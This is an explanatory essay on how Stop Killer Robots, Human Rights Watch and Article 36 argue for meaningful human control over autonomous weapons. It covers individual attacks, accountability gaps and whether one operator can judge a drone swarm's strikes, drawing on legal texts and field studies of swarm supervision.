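# Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 on drone swarms and meaningful human control

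## Who the three groups are and why they want people to decide on attacks

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without a person choosing each target. Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses around the world, and Article 36, a small British organisation that specialises in weapons, helped to found the coalition and still sit on its steering committee. All three hold that a person must make a real judgement about each attack a weapon carries out. Their reasoning also applies when someone is nominally in charge, because an operator who directs dozens of armed drones at once may not be judging any of their attacks.

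### Three organisations with a shared history

Before Human Rights Watch took up the subject, its arms division had led the campaigns behind the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines and the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). The laser protocol is the closest precedent for what the coalition first wanted, because governments banned the weapon before armies fielded it.

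Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, two veterans of the campaign against cluster munitions, founded Article 36 in Oslo on 21 January 2011. It is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether international law forbids the weapons they develop or acquire. In March 2012 it called for a ban on autonomous armed robots. *Ban autonomous armed robots* (Bolton, Nash and Moyes, 2012) starts from the landmine, arguing that armies can rarely use victim-triggered weapons in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. It presents systems that select and attack targets autonomously as the next pressing challenge. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) describes the organisation as the first NGO to call for such a ban. A group of specialists had already set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control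 in 2009 to press for international action, and the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams had called for a ban in an article in April 2011.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition dates from 19 October 2012, when representatives of seven organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, met in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) lists the other five as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences. Article 36 organised the public launch in London in April 2013, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator. By the end of that year the coalition had 48 member organisations in 23 countries. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now lists more than 300 member organisations, working across more than 75 countries.

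Human Rights Watch coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2021, and the three groups are still linked through individuals. Elizabeth Minor, the coalition's head of policy since August 2025, came from Article 36. Paddy Walker, whose biography appears in Article 36's *Who we are*, co-chairs the London Committee of Human Rights Watch. Because of these ties, a claim made by all three is best treated as one body of argument, and independent confirmation has to come from other sources.

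### Swarms and the rules on attack

In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of many drones or other robots that communicate and coordinate their actions, though journalists use the word more loosely. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, described several events that the press had called swarms but that did not fit this definition. The drones in the 2018 Winter Olympics show flew programmed patterns and did not interact. In a coordinated Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy, people steered the drones remotely, and the drones did not coordinate among themselves. The distinction can be hard to draw, because one application can send commands to many drones at once without the drones exchanging any information. As of February 2021, Verbruggen judged that no true swarm had yet appeared on a battlefield, but several armed forces were already trying to build one.

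This difference affects human control because someone who launches fifty separately programmed drones has decided beforehand what each is supposed to do, while each drone in a swarm acts partly in response to the others and to what they encounter. Verbruggen warned that a swarm's behaviour could be unpredictable enough to risk breaches of international law.

Three rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell military targets from civilians and never to target civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires the attacker to take every feasible step beforehand to minimize harm to civilians.

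### Losing Humanity

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic jointly published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012, a month after the New York meeting. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who works for both institutions, wrote it and divided robotic weapons into three classes. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the robot can do both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction. The armed drones of 2012 belonged to the first class, since a person made the final decision to fire.

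Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" to mean the third class and also weapons with a person on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the weapons are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons".

Human Rights Watch's discussion of C-RAM and Iron Dome shows how an operator can have a formal veto over a weapon but almost no chance to use it. C-RAM is a gun system that American forces first deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but Human Rights Watch quoted the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who wrote that the operator has half a second to override the machine and that few people will challenge what they take to be its better judgement. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts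 rockets, also has to decide almost instantly whether to fire. Human Rights Watch classed both defences as automatic rather than fully autonomous. It followed the roboticist Noel Sharkey, for whom an automatic machine runs through a programmed sequence while an autonomous one adjusts to open and unstructured surroundings.

The same reasoning could apply to someone who has several minutes but forty drones to watch. *Losing Humanity* mentions swarms in a survey of military forecasts, which includes a 2011 British Ministry of Defence estimate that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. In the C-RAM and Iron Dome cases, though, the operator's problem is speed, and the definition sets no threshold for time or number of weapons. Extending the definition to one operator with many drones would require separate evidence about how many a person can supervise.

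Human Rights Watch's legal argument was that robots could not make the judgements the law requires. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand a person's intentions, and Human Rights Watch held that a robot could not. It also thought that robots could not judge proportionality or military necessity (the rule that force must serve a real military purpose), because both call for subjective decisions. Roboticists had proposed remedies, including algorithms that would analyse combat situations quantitatively and "strong AI" that would try to mimic human thought, but Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons would still lack the human qualities the law presupposes. It added that they would probably violate the Martens Clause, which protects people where no specific treaty applies and appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

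Its other arguments do not depend on the laws of war. Soldiers sometimes hold back out of compassion, and troops may refuse to fire on their own people, but a dictator using robots would face neither restraint. Leaders who risk no soldiers may also go to war more readily, which would shift the danger onto civilians. Human Rights Watch granted that robots would not kill out of fear or anger and that fewer military casualties would be good, but it thought the drawbacks outweighed these benefits. Its main recommendation was a binding treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It said no such weapon existed yet, and some experts expected them in 20 to 30 years, so the ban the coalition demanded at its launch was pre-emptive.

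### Accountability and human rights

*Losing Humanity* asked who would answer for an unlawful killing by a robot and found every candidate unsatisfactory. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) examines the candidates in detail. A crime requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. A robot could commit the act, such as killing a surrendering soldier, but it would have no intentions, and no court could deter or punish it. The operator would be directly responsible only if they deployed the robot intending to commit a crime.

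That leaves command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for a subordinate's crime if the superior knew or had reason to know of it, had effective control over the subordinate, and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch found problems with each part of this doctrine. Since a robot cannot commit a crime, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The commander may not foresee what the robot will do, may be unable to stop it because it acts too fast or the communications link has failed, and cannot punish it afterwards. Human Rights Watch found civil suits no more promising, because American law gives the military and its contractors broad immunity. A scheme that paid victims without proof of fault would compensate them without holding anyone responsible.

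The accountability gap is narrower than it first appears. Human Rights Watch accepted that a court or tribunal could assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon "relatively easily", and that operators with criminal intent could face prosecution. It could not find a person to blame for harm that nobody intended. Its comparison of the robot to a subordinate soldier is also open to dispute. If the robot is simply a weapon, the commander has attacked with it, and the issue is what he or she should have foreseen. Human Rights Watch replied that the operator would be unlikely to have foreseen civilian casualties. That reply is persuasive for an unpredictable weapon, but much less persuasive for one that the operator understands well and confines to a small area.

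In the same discussion, Human Rights Watch remarked in passing that a robot would not be the kind of weapon at issue if an operator exercised oversight, effective review and a veto over its specific targets and strikes. On this view, the accountability problem begins when review stops being effective, even if an operator is still at the console.

Ten years later, Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extended the argument beyond the battlefield. It built on the group's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) and doubled the number of rights and principles at issue to six: life, peaceful assembly, privacy, remedy, human dignity and non-discrimination. Docherty, again the lead author, said in the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that she expected the weapons to spread to policing and border control.

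Police work under tighter rules than soldiers. They may use lethal force only if it is necessary to protect life, proportionate to the threat, and a last resort. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine would apply all three tests badly. It could miss a tone of voice or a facial expression, it could not talk anyone down, and it might mistake people's fear of it for a threat. Protesters bring gas masks, helmets and mock weapons to make a point, and a peaceful crowd may push and shove. The UN Human Rights Committee had already said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly. Human Rights Watch also expected biased training data to lead to discrimination, and thought developers would probably need mass surveillance to train and test the systems.

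Human Rights Watch has made these technical claims more cautiously since 2012, when it wrote that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable" of meeting the standards of the law of war. In 2025 it wrote of "serious doubts", and in places of what machines could not do "at least at this point". The caution is sensible, since a forecast about what software cannot recognise can go out of date. The argument from dignity does not carry that risk. Human Rights Watch objected that weapons reduce people to data points when they select them by a target profile, a pattern of sensor data such as weight, heat or sound, and it held that this wrong would remain if the technical problems went away. It conceded that soldiers and police sometimes violate rights egregiously, and answered that people, unlike machines, are able to uphold rights. That is true, but it does not settle whether a particular machine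 would wrongly kill more people than the soldiers or officers it replaced.

### From a ban to a treaty that also regulates

In 2015 Human Rights Watch rejected regulation outright. Some defenders of autonomous weapons had proposed restricting them to places without civilians, or to targets such as mobile launchers for nuclear missiles. Human Rights Watch replied that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe strikes on lone targets in empty desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use these weapons widely in populated areas. In 2018 Human Rights Watch was still asking for a pre-emptive ban.

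By April 2025 the demand was for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons systems that target people or that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. The treaty would also regulate all other autonomous weapons systems so that people keep meaningful control over their use. Human Rights Watch was still pressing for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published on 12 November. The following week, governments met to review the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum where they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

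The change is probably due in part to the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a paper for the 2013 launch, had placed the ban within a wider duty to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch adopted this language gradually. In 2012 it described fully autonomous weapons as those that worked "without human intervention", and in 2015 as those without meaningful human control. Its *Making the Case* (2016) uses the longer phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". When the test is how well people control a weapon, a ban on one type of machine no longer covers every case, because an army can use the same weapon with proper control one day and without it the next.

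The later position goes further than the earlier one in some respects. It covers every weapon that selects and engages targets from sensor data, including defences like Iron Dome, and it rules out any that target people. But the regulations Human Rights Watch now has in mind include limits on area, duration and types of target, and in 2015 it objected that armies abandon such limits in the heat of battle.

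## What Article 36 means by meaningful human control over individual attacks

A treaty that judges weapons by how well people control them needs an explanation of what good control is. Article 36 began to provide one in April 2013, in a paper on British policy that it wrote for the coalition's launch. The month before, a defence minister had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the pledge, but pointed to a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence seemed to allow weapons to operate without human control.

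The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. It considered this "entirely legal" provided the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war. It expected distinction and proportionality to be hard for a machine, but treated this as a problem of software, testing and money. It thought some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" against easily recognised targets in uncluttered surroundings.

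Article 36 answered that proportionality has no solution for software to find. Nobody can say exactly when civilian harm outweighs military advantage, and the law has force because people who could break it choose to follow it. The minister's pledge also promised very little. Someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, even if the weapon is fully autonomous, so "human control" without an adjective such as "meaningful" is compatible with almost anything.

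Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a specific object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that require "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". The later objection to one operator directing many armed drones derives from this limit.

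The information requirement is hard to reconcile with some weapons already in service. Sensor-fuzed munitions select vehicles after launch, and their defenders argue that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. But the operator cannot know why the munition will choose one vehicle over another. By 2016 Article 36 had moved to an easier requirement, that users know what types of object a weapon will treat as targets.

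### Two premises and four elements

Richard Moyes developed the idea with Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, and took it to a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016. His background paper, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not exercising substantive control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the think tank Center for a New American Security, had described an extreme case in which someone sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on.

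The premises establish that control must be substantial, but not how substantial. Moyes proposed four elements for judging it:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its everyday users should understand how it works, and if it fails it should do so without causing outcomes they wanted to avoid.
- The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate. This includes the kind of force, since a warhead that scatters fragments widely poses different risks from one that strikes narrowly.
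- A person must judge and act while the information is still fresh. If a weapon runs for a long time, someone may need a way to stop it.
- Accountability must cover the commander and also the people who produce the weapon and the intelligence.

None of this requires a person to fire every shot. In a companion paper for the same meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) allowed that another system or process might make a timely intervention instead of a person. Roff put it more bluntly in *Magnifying human confusion*, written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law after an April 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. She wrote that the concept had always been about processes and rules, and never meant physical control over a weapon or a button press for every engagement.

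Moyes's most usable claim is that, in any given environment, a weapon that operates over a larger area for longer is less predictable, and so less under control. The commander knows less about what is there, people and vehicles come and go, and the commander's intentions may change after launch. This seems right, but it only helps compare uses of a weapon in equally complex surroundings. Moyes pointed out that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller area on land, so the claim doesn't set a general limit in square kilometres or hours.

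### The argument from the law of war

Moyes also argued that existing law already presupposes human judgement on each attack. His reasoning, which draws on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, runs as follows:

1. The law of war addresses people. A weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is not applying the rule of distinction. It is running a process whose results a commander has to anticipate.
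2. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the objective, choose the means and method, and in some circumstances cancel the attack.
3. Under Articles 51 and 52, an attack must have a specific military objective, and that objective must offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The people who decide on the attack have to assess that advantage.
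4. A person must therefore make a legal judgement about this objective at this time, and must have some means of acting on it.
5. It follows that a machine may not go from one attack to the next until a person has judged the next one. Nor may it set its own military objective.

Moyes argues that programming the judgement into the machine beforehand would not be enough, because it abandons the case-by-case approach on which these rules depend. This objection, like the argument from dignity, would still apply if the software improved.

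The fourth step is the most disputed. The duties in Article 57 bind the human attacker, but *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that attackers can meet their obligations in some circumstances by relying on autonomous systems, while in others they may need to be directly involved. Experts also disagree about the word "specific". At a workshop that SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, drew on for its study of the law, they split over what an attacker must foresee. Some thought it was enough to know the type of target and the area, while others thought the attacker must know when and where the weapon will strike. The United States takes the more permissive view that a commander may use a weapon to select and engage specific targets that he or she did not know of when activating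 it.

These objections still leave a person with the duty to judge the attack. They concern how much that person must know and how far ahead the judgement can be made. Moyes himself denied that existing law straightforwardly confines autonomous weapons within very narrow limits.

### How one attack could come to cover an operation

The larger a single attack can be, the less the argument rules out. Legally, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, and it may involve several strikes on several objects. Moyes feared that autonomy would stretch the term. Commanders are supposed to make legal judgements at the tactical level, about particular events in a limited place and time. If a weapon can search a whole district for a day and strike whatever matches its target profile, its users may begin to call all of that day's strikes one attack and approve them once.

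Suppose a commander expects such a day to destroy forty military trucks and kill ten civilians, and finds this proportionate. If the commander could have foreseen that all ten would die in a strike on one nearly worthless truck, that strike would be unlawful if judged separately, but approving the whole day at once would hide it. Moyes warned of this danger when he said that a large operation might be judged acceptable on its broad expected outcome while containing individual violations.

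Roff and Moyes therefore required control at the tactical level and would not accept orders from operational or strategic commanders as a substitute. They thought that requiring autonomous weapons to comply with the law was not enough, because new technology could change how armies interpret "attack". Moyes made a similar point about national weapon reviews, which test a weapon against legal rules that the weapon's use may be loosening.

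The fear is plausible, though neither 2016 paper gives an example of an army that has redefined an attack this way. Additional Protocol I already provides some protection, because it forbids bombardment that treats clearly separated military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. The risk of stretching the definition is therefore greater in open country, on roads and at sea.

In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), Moyes focused on the weapon's sensors. With a traditional gun or bomb, a person decides where and when to apply force. An autonomous weapon applies force to anything that fits its target profile, at a place and time that nobody has specified. The profile only approximates the targets its designers intended. An antipersonnel mine that responds to more than 10 kilograms of pressure will also respond to animals and vehicles. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kilograms,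 but Moyes cited Loughborough University research showing that a skipping child can easily exceed that.

A commander thus has to know what else fits the profile and whether any of it is nearby. The rules Moyes suggested included bans on profiles that represent people and on profiles that change during use. Commanders would also have to control where a weapon operates, for how long, and how many times it may apply force in one attack. The number matters because errors accumulate. If each engagement had an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong thing, forty engagements would carry a 55 per cent chance of at least one mistake. Forty human decisions with the same error rate would carry the same risk, so the arithmetic supports limits on force more directly than it supports human judgement.

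### Human Rights Watch's stricter version

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic took up the phrase in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for the same Geneva meeting. They wrote that control must cover the selection and engagement of targets and apply to individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". They also borrowed a fuller description of control from Article 36, which covers when, where and how an army uses a weapon, against whom or what, and with what effects.

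A commander with this kind of control "would choose when weapons fire on targets". Human Rights Watch concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee such control. Moyes's looser version could permit a weapon to fire at a moment its user has not chosen, provided the user understands the weapon and has sufficiently limited where and for how long it operates.

The closest precedent in the memorandum is the 1997 landmine treaty, which bans mines set off by their victims but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. A 1907 convention bans unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Human Rights Watch also cited the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court found that the United States supported the contra rebels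 but was not responsible for their violations, because it lacked effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred.

That case is a reason to focus on specific operations, but it also shows that a party can escape responsibility by lacking control. To address this, Human Rights Watch and the clinic proposed making control a legal duty. A commander could then face prosecution for using a weapon without control, even if nothing unlawful resulted.

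### Is the concept too vague?

The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. By Human Rights Watch's count, at least nine states addressed the concept of human control at the CCW's 2014 meeting of experts, and at least 27 did a year later. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters of control over individual attacks. But people often left out Article 36's words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that some wanted control over weapon systems, some over their critical functions, and some over individual attacks. It also called "meaningful" inherently subjective. Ekelhof complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous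 Weapons* (2019) that nobody knew what the concept meant in practice.

Moyes replied that critics who focused on the word "meaningful" had missed the point, because states could say "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead and would still have to decide what kind of control they needed. This is a fair answer to governments that simply prefer another word, as the United States and Israel did with "appropriate human judgment" and the CCW's drafters later did with their own wording. UNIDIR added that the law of war already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering".

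This answer is less satisfying for an officer who needs to know whether tomorrow's mission complies. Moyes presented the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to structure debate, not as its conclusion, and Roff recalled that he privately called it a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. It did get them talking, but after ten years Roff found that the standards for meaningful control had become "sliding goal posts".

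Horowitz and Scharre sought a firmer standard in how armies already fight. They warned that an undefined phrase could become an "empty platitude", and argued that no definition will win acceptance if it condemns weapons that armies use without controversy. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Soldiers using catapults never had such awareness, and a soldier with a sling cannot stop the stone after releasing it. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers for information. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that, once activated, can fire at incoming missiles without a human command for each one.

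"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer" favors Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information and proposes a three-part standard. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, they must have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, and designers, testers and trainers must make effective control possible.

Current practice is an unreliable benchmark, however. Horowitz and Scharre themselves mention that the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War, killing the pilots. Another post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons: operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), used the example of a routine F-16 mission with GPS-guided bombs to question whether directly operating a weapon amounts to meaningful control. The primer's standard also refers to "the use of weapons" rather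 than individual attacks. It requires enough information to act lawfully, so if the law allows one attack to cover a whole district, one informed decision could satisfy the standard.

Some scholars of law and ethics would replace the search for a single standard with a five-level scale, from a person who selects and engages every target to a program that does both without further human involvement. By default a person would choose each target, though a program could suggest candidates. States could agree on exceptions, such as supervised defences that fire only at incoming missiles. An officer would learn much more about a particular weapon from this scheme than from the word "meaningful", but governments would have to agree on the exceptions.

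### Where one attack ends

The biggest gap in Article 36's account is the lack of a clear boundary between one attack and the next. Moyes illustrated it with a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in a group. If the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about, one legal judgement may be reasonable. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about their surroundings, and at some point a single judgement is no longer reasonable. Moyes conceded that the law alone does not settle where that point is, and that his four elements do not immediately settle it either.

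Roff and Moyes likewise left open how close together the targets must be and how long an attack may last. In another 2016 paper, *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Article 36 was still asking the British government what autonomous weapons implied for the concept of an "individual attack". In 2019 Moyes considered limiting how many times a weapon may apply force in one attack, but thought any number might be arbitrary and settled for general principles.

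The amount of work the campaign's rule requires of a commander can therefore vary widely. Forty military vehicles parked in one isolated depot could probably count as one attack and need one judgement. If the same vehicles were scattered among civilian traffic along sixty kilometres of road, Article 36's reasoning would require several judgements, perhaps as many as forty.

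## Why the groups doubt that one operator can control a swarm

One person could judge forty scattered vehicles separately over a day, but would find this far harder if forty drones located them all within minutes and that person had to answer for every strike. The campaign groups have seldom made this argument explicitly. Article 36 has written specifically about swarms, as has PAX, a Dutch peace group that helped to found Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots have mostly made general points about speed, vetoes and limits set in advance, which apply to swarms only by implication.

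### What the groups have said

The most direct statement of this doubt is Article 36's *Swarms* (2019), a discussion paper for the CCW. It came out as the British government was putting £2.5 million into "swarm squadrons" meant to confuse and overwhelm enemy air defences. Brehm (2019) reprinted the full text in *Envisioning Sustainable Security*. Article 36 was especially worried about the idea that a single operator could control a large swarm, fearing that the "cognitive load" would be too great, and about emergent behaviour, meaning group patterns that nobody programmed into the individual drones. It doubted that anyone could predict such behaviour well enough to make the legal and ethical assessments an attack requires.

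An army can reduce each operator's workload by assigning more operators, but a group may be no better than one person at predicting what a swarm will do. Article 36 did not say how many drones would be too many. It also did not ask for a separate political process on swarms, since it thought rules on autonomous weapons and armed drones would deal with much of the problem.

PAX came closer to a full argument in *Increasing complexity*, where Kayser and Pletsch (2023) warned that the user of a swarm might have to make "multiple legal and moral judgements in a short period of time". They thought the number of drones meant to use force mattered more than the total, because scouts add little to the legal assessment, and that it also mattered whether the swarm was attacking one target or several. They added that a fault in one drone could spread to others.

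In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) discussed weapons systems made of widely dispersed parts, though it did not use the word "swarm". An armed drone is part of an autonomous weapons system if it fires on instructions from a separate computer and sensor, but not if it fires at a target its operator has chosen. Article 36 concluded that rules should concern people's understanding and control of individual attacks. An army therefore could not defend a swarm by pointing out that a person can steer each of its drones.

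In its opening statement to the CCW experts, *CCW GGE Meeting, 4-8 March 2024* (2024), Stop Killer Robots objected to weapons whose operator does not determine "specifically where, when or against what force is applied". It did not mention swarms, but the objection would apply to many uses of them. That November, in *CCW Annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 13-15 November 2024* (2024), the group warned of the harm that comes from "seeking to increase the speed of violence". Human Rights Watch also did not mention swarms in its CCW statements of May 2025 and September 2026.

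### The argument, with invented figures

None of the groups has set the argument out in steps, but their claims fit together as follows:

1. Each attack needs its own human judgement, made close to the time of the attack.
2. A swarm can carry out many attacks within a short time.
3. One person cannot judge all of them in that time.
4. A veto, or limits set in advance, cannot replace the missing judgements.
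5. One person directing such a swarm therefore lacks meaningful human control over its individual attacks.

Suppose that one operator directs 40 drones, which together make 20 strikes in five minutes. These figures are invented. If the strikes are evenly spaced and the operator does nothing else, they have 15 seconds for each strike.

If all 20 strikes fall on one artillery battery in an empty field, the 15 seconds hardly matter. The guns, ammunition and trucks are in one place, so the operator can study it before launch and make a single judgement about the whole attack. If the drones are instead hunting military vehicles across a town, one truck may be parked beside a clinic, another in a yard and a third moving through traffic. The operator then has to make 20 judgements, because the surroundings and the likely harm to civilians differ from strike to strike.

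If a careful look at each vehicle takes 90 seconds, the 20 judgements take half an hour. The army could assign six operators and keep to its five minutes, make the swarm wait for its one operator, or let most of the strikes go ahead without a judgement. The argument rules out only the last option. It concerns how many separate judgements each person must make per minute. Limiting the number of drones would be a poor substitute for limiting that rate, because a hundred drones that together strike once an hour would leave the operator plenty of time.

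Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, puts the battery life of an ordinary commercial drone at about 20 minutes, so if the forty drones waited for the operator, some would have to turn back before the operator had finished.

### When a person has already chosen the targets

A swarm sometimes carries out a single attack. Armies want swarms partly to overwhelm one well-defended target, such as a warship or an air defence site, and a person can judge that attack as a whole. Human Rights Watch would probably answer that armies will also use swarms against other targets, as it has argued about cluster munitions. That is a reason to worry about how armies will use swarms in general, but it does not show that the operator lacks control when a swarm attacks one of these targets.

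A person may also choose several targets beforehand and leave only the tactics to the drones. Peter Asaro, a spokesperson for the campaign and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is quoted on this case in Stanford CIS's *‘Motley Crew’ Is The Unsettling Future Of Drone Warfare*. He called a system semi-autonomous if human operators approve a set of targets and the drones work out among themselves how to attack them. If the drones can add targets without human approval, he called it an autonomous weapon and "a serious concern". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for UNIDIR, described a similar division of labour in which a person picks the target and authorises the swarm to engage it, and the swarm decides which drones to send based on where they are and what they carry.

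Asaro's distinction removes much of the time pressure in the town. The operator could spend an hour before launch looking at pictures of the 20 vehicles and approve each one. But a truck that was alone at noon may be next to a bus ten minutes later, so someone would have to look again before the strike. The second look might be quicker, since the operator already knows that the truck is military. An approval could stay valid for much longer for a bridge or a bunker, although people may still come and go around it. The distinction also doesn't settle how carefully the operator approved the list.

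Ukrainian forces already use swarming software on a small scale. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations, usually with three drones and sometimes as many as eight. In a typical mission, an operator gives the drones an area to search and permission to attack an enemy position there. One drone scouts, and two others carrying small bombs coordinate to determine which of them will release its bomb and when.

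Swarmer's record does not show how many attacks one person can judge, because three drones attacking one trench do not overload an operator. The record is a better test of Asaro's distinction. If the operator confirms the trench after the scout has found it, a person has chosen the target, but if the permission covers whatever the drones find in the area, the operator has approved only a place and a type of target.

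Other developers advertise much larger swarms. Kayser and Pletsch described Legion-X, an Israeli system that combines ground and aerial vehicles under a single point of mission control. Its software condenses the sensor data for an operator with a tablet, who must approve each engagement. They warned that this approval step could disappear in future. As long as it remains, the swarm has to wait for the operator, but it is unclear how well the operator can judge each engagement.

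### What studies of operators have measured

The early literature supported the groups' doubts, although much of it came from simulations and laboratories. Verbruggen reviewed it in *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) and found that each added drone makes a swarm harder to follow, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially. Operators can lose track when they have too much to do or when automation leaves them too little to do. They also struggled to tell what state a swarm was in and how it would respond to a command.

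A year later, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concluded that direct control of each robot in a swarm was "both impossible and counterproductive", and that people would have to control the swarm as a whole. They also noted that few studies had investigated how to do this effectively.

Field tests have since shown that one person can manage a large group of robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commander of a mixed swarm of drones and ground vehicles during the final exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at US Army urban training sites. Adams said in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that her team deployed more than 100 vehicles at once and collected data over about ten days. The commander used a virtual reality interface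 to select "plays", which are group tasks planned in advance, and adjust them to the situation, much as a quarterback does, rather than steering the vehicles. An algorithm used data from physiological sensors to estimate the commander's workload from five components, and Adams asked for the commander's own ratings every ten minutes.

The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. Adams said the peaks typically lasted three to five minutes and came in very stressful situations, such as a day with winds of 29 miles an hour. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, in one segment of a mission, the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and 95 per cent of the estimates were in the normal range.

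This is good evidence that one person can manage 100 robots, at least with a well-designed interface and robots that handle routine problems themselves. It is much weaker evidence that one person can judge that many robots' attacks. The commander had to deal with wind, lost radio links and vehicles that got in each other's way. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) dealt with the last problem separately. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, in which robots found mission objects using printed tags and Bluetooth beacons. When the operator drew a gesture on the map to "secure" a threat, the software chose the tagged object nearest to the gesture. Because the objects were tagged, nobody had to judge whether a man beside a truck was a fighter or a mechanic.

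Short peaks also matter more when a swarm is firing. At the rate in the invented example, the swarm would make about 14 strikes in 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

A low workload also does not prove that a commander is in control, because the commander may have very little left to decide. Adams found that workload rose while the commander was preparing a play and fell sharply once the commander had issued it. Launching the full mission plan made no difference to workload, because the commander only had to press a button. Article 36 starts from the premise that pressing a button is not enough for control.

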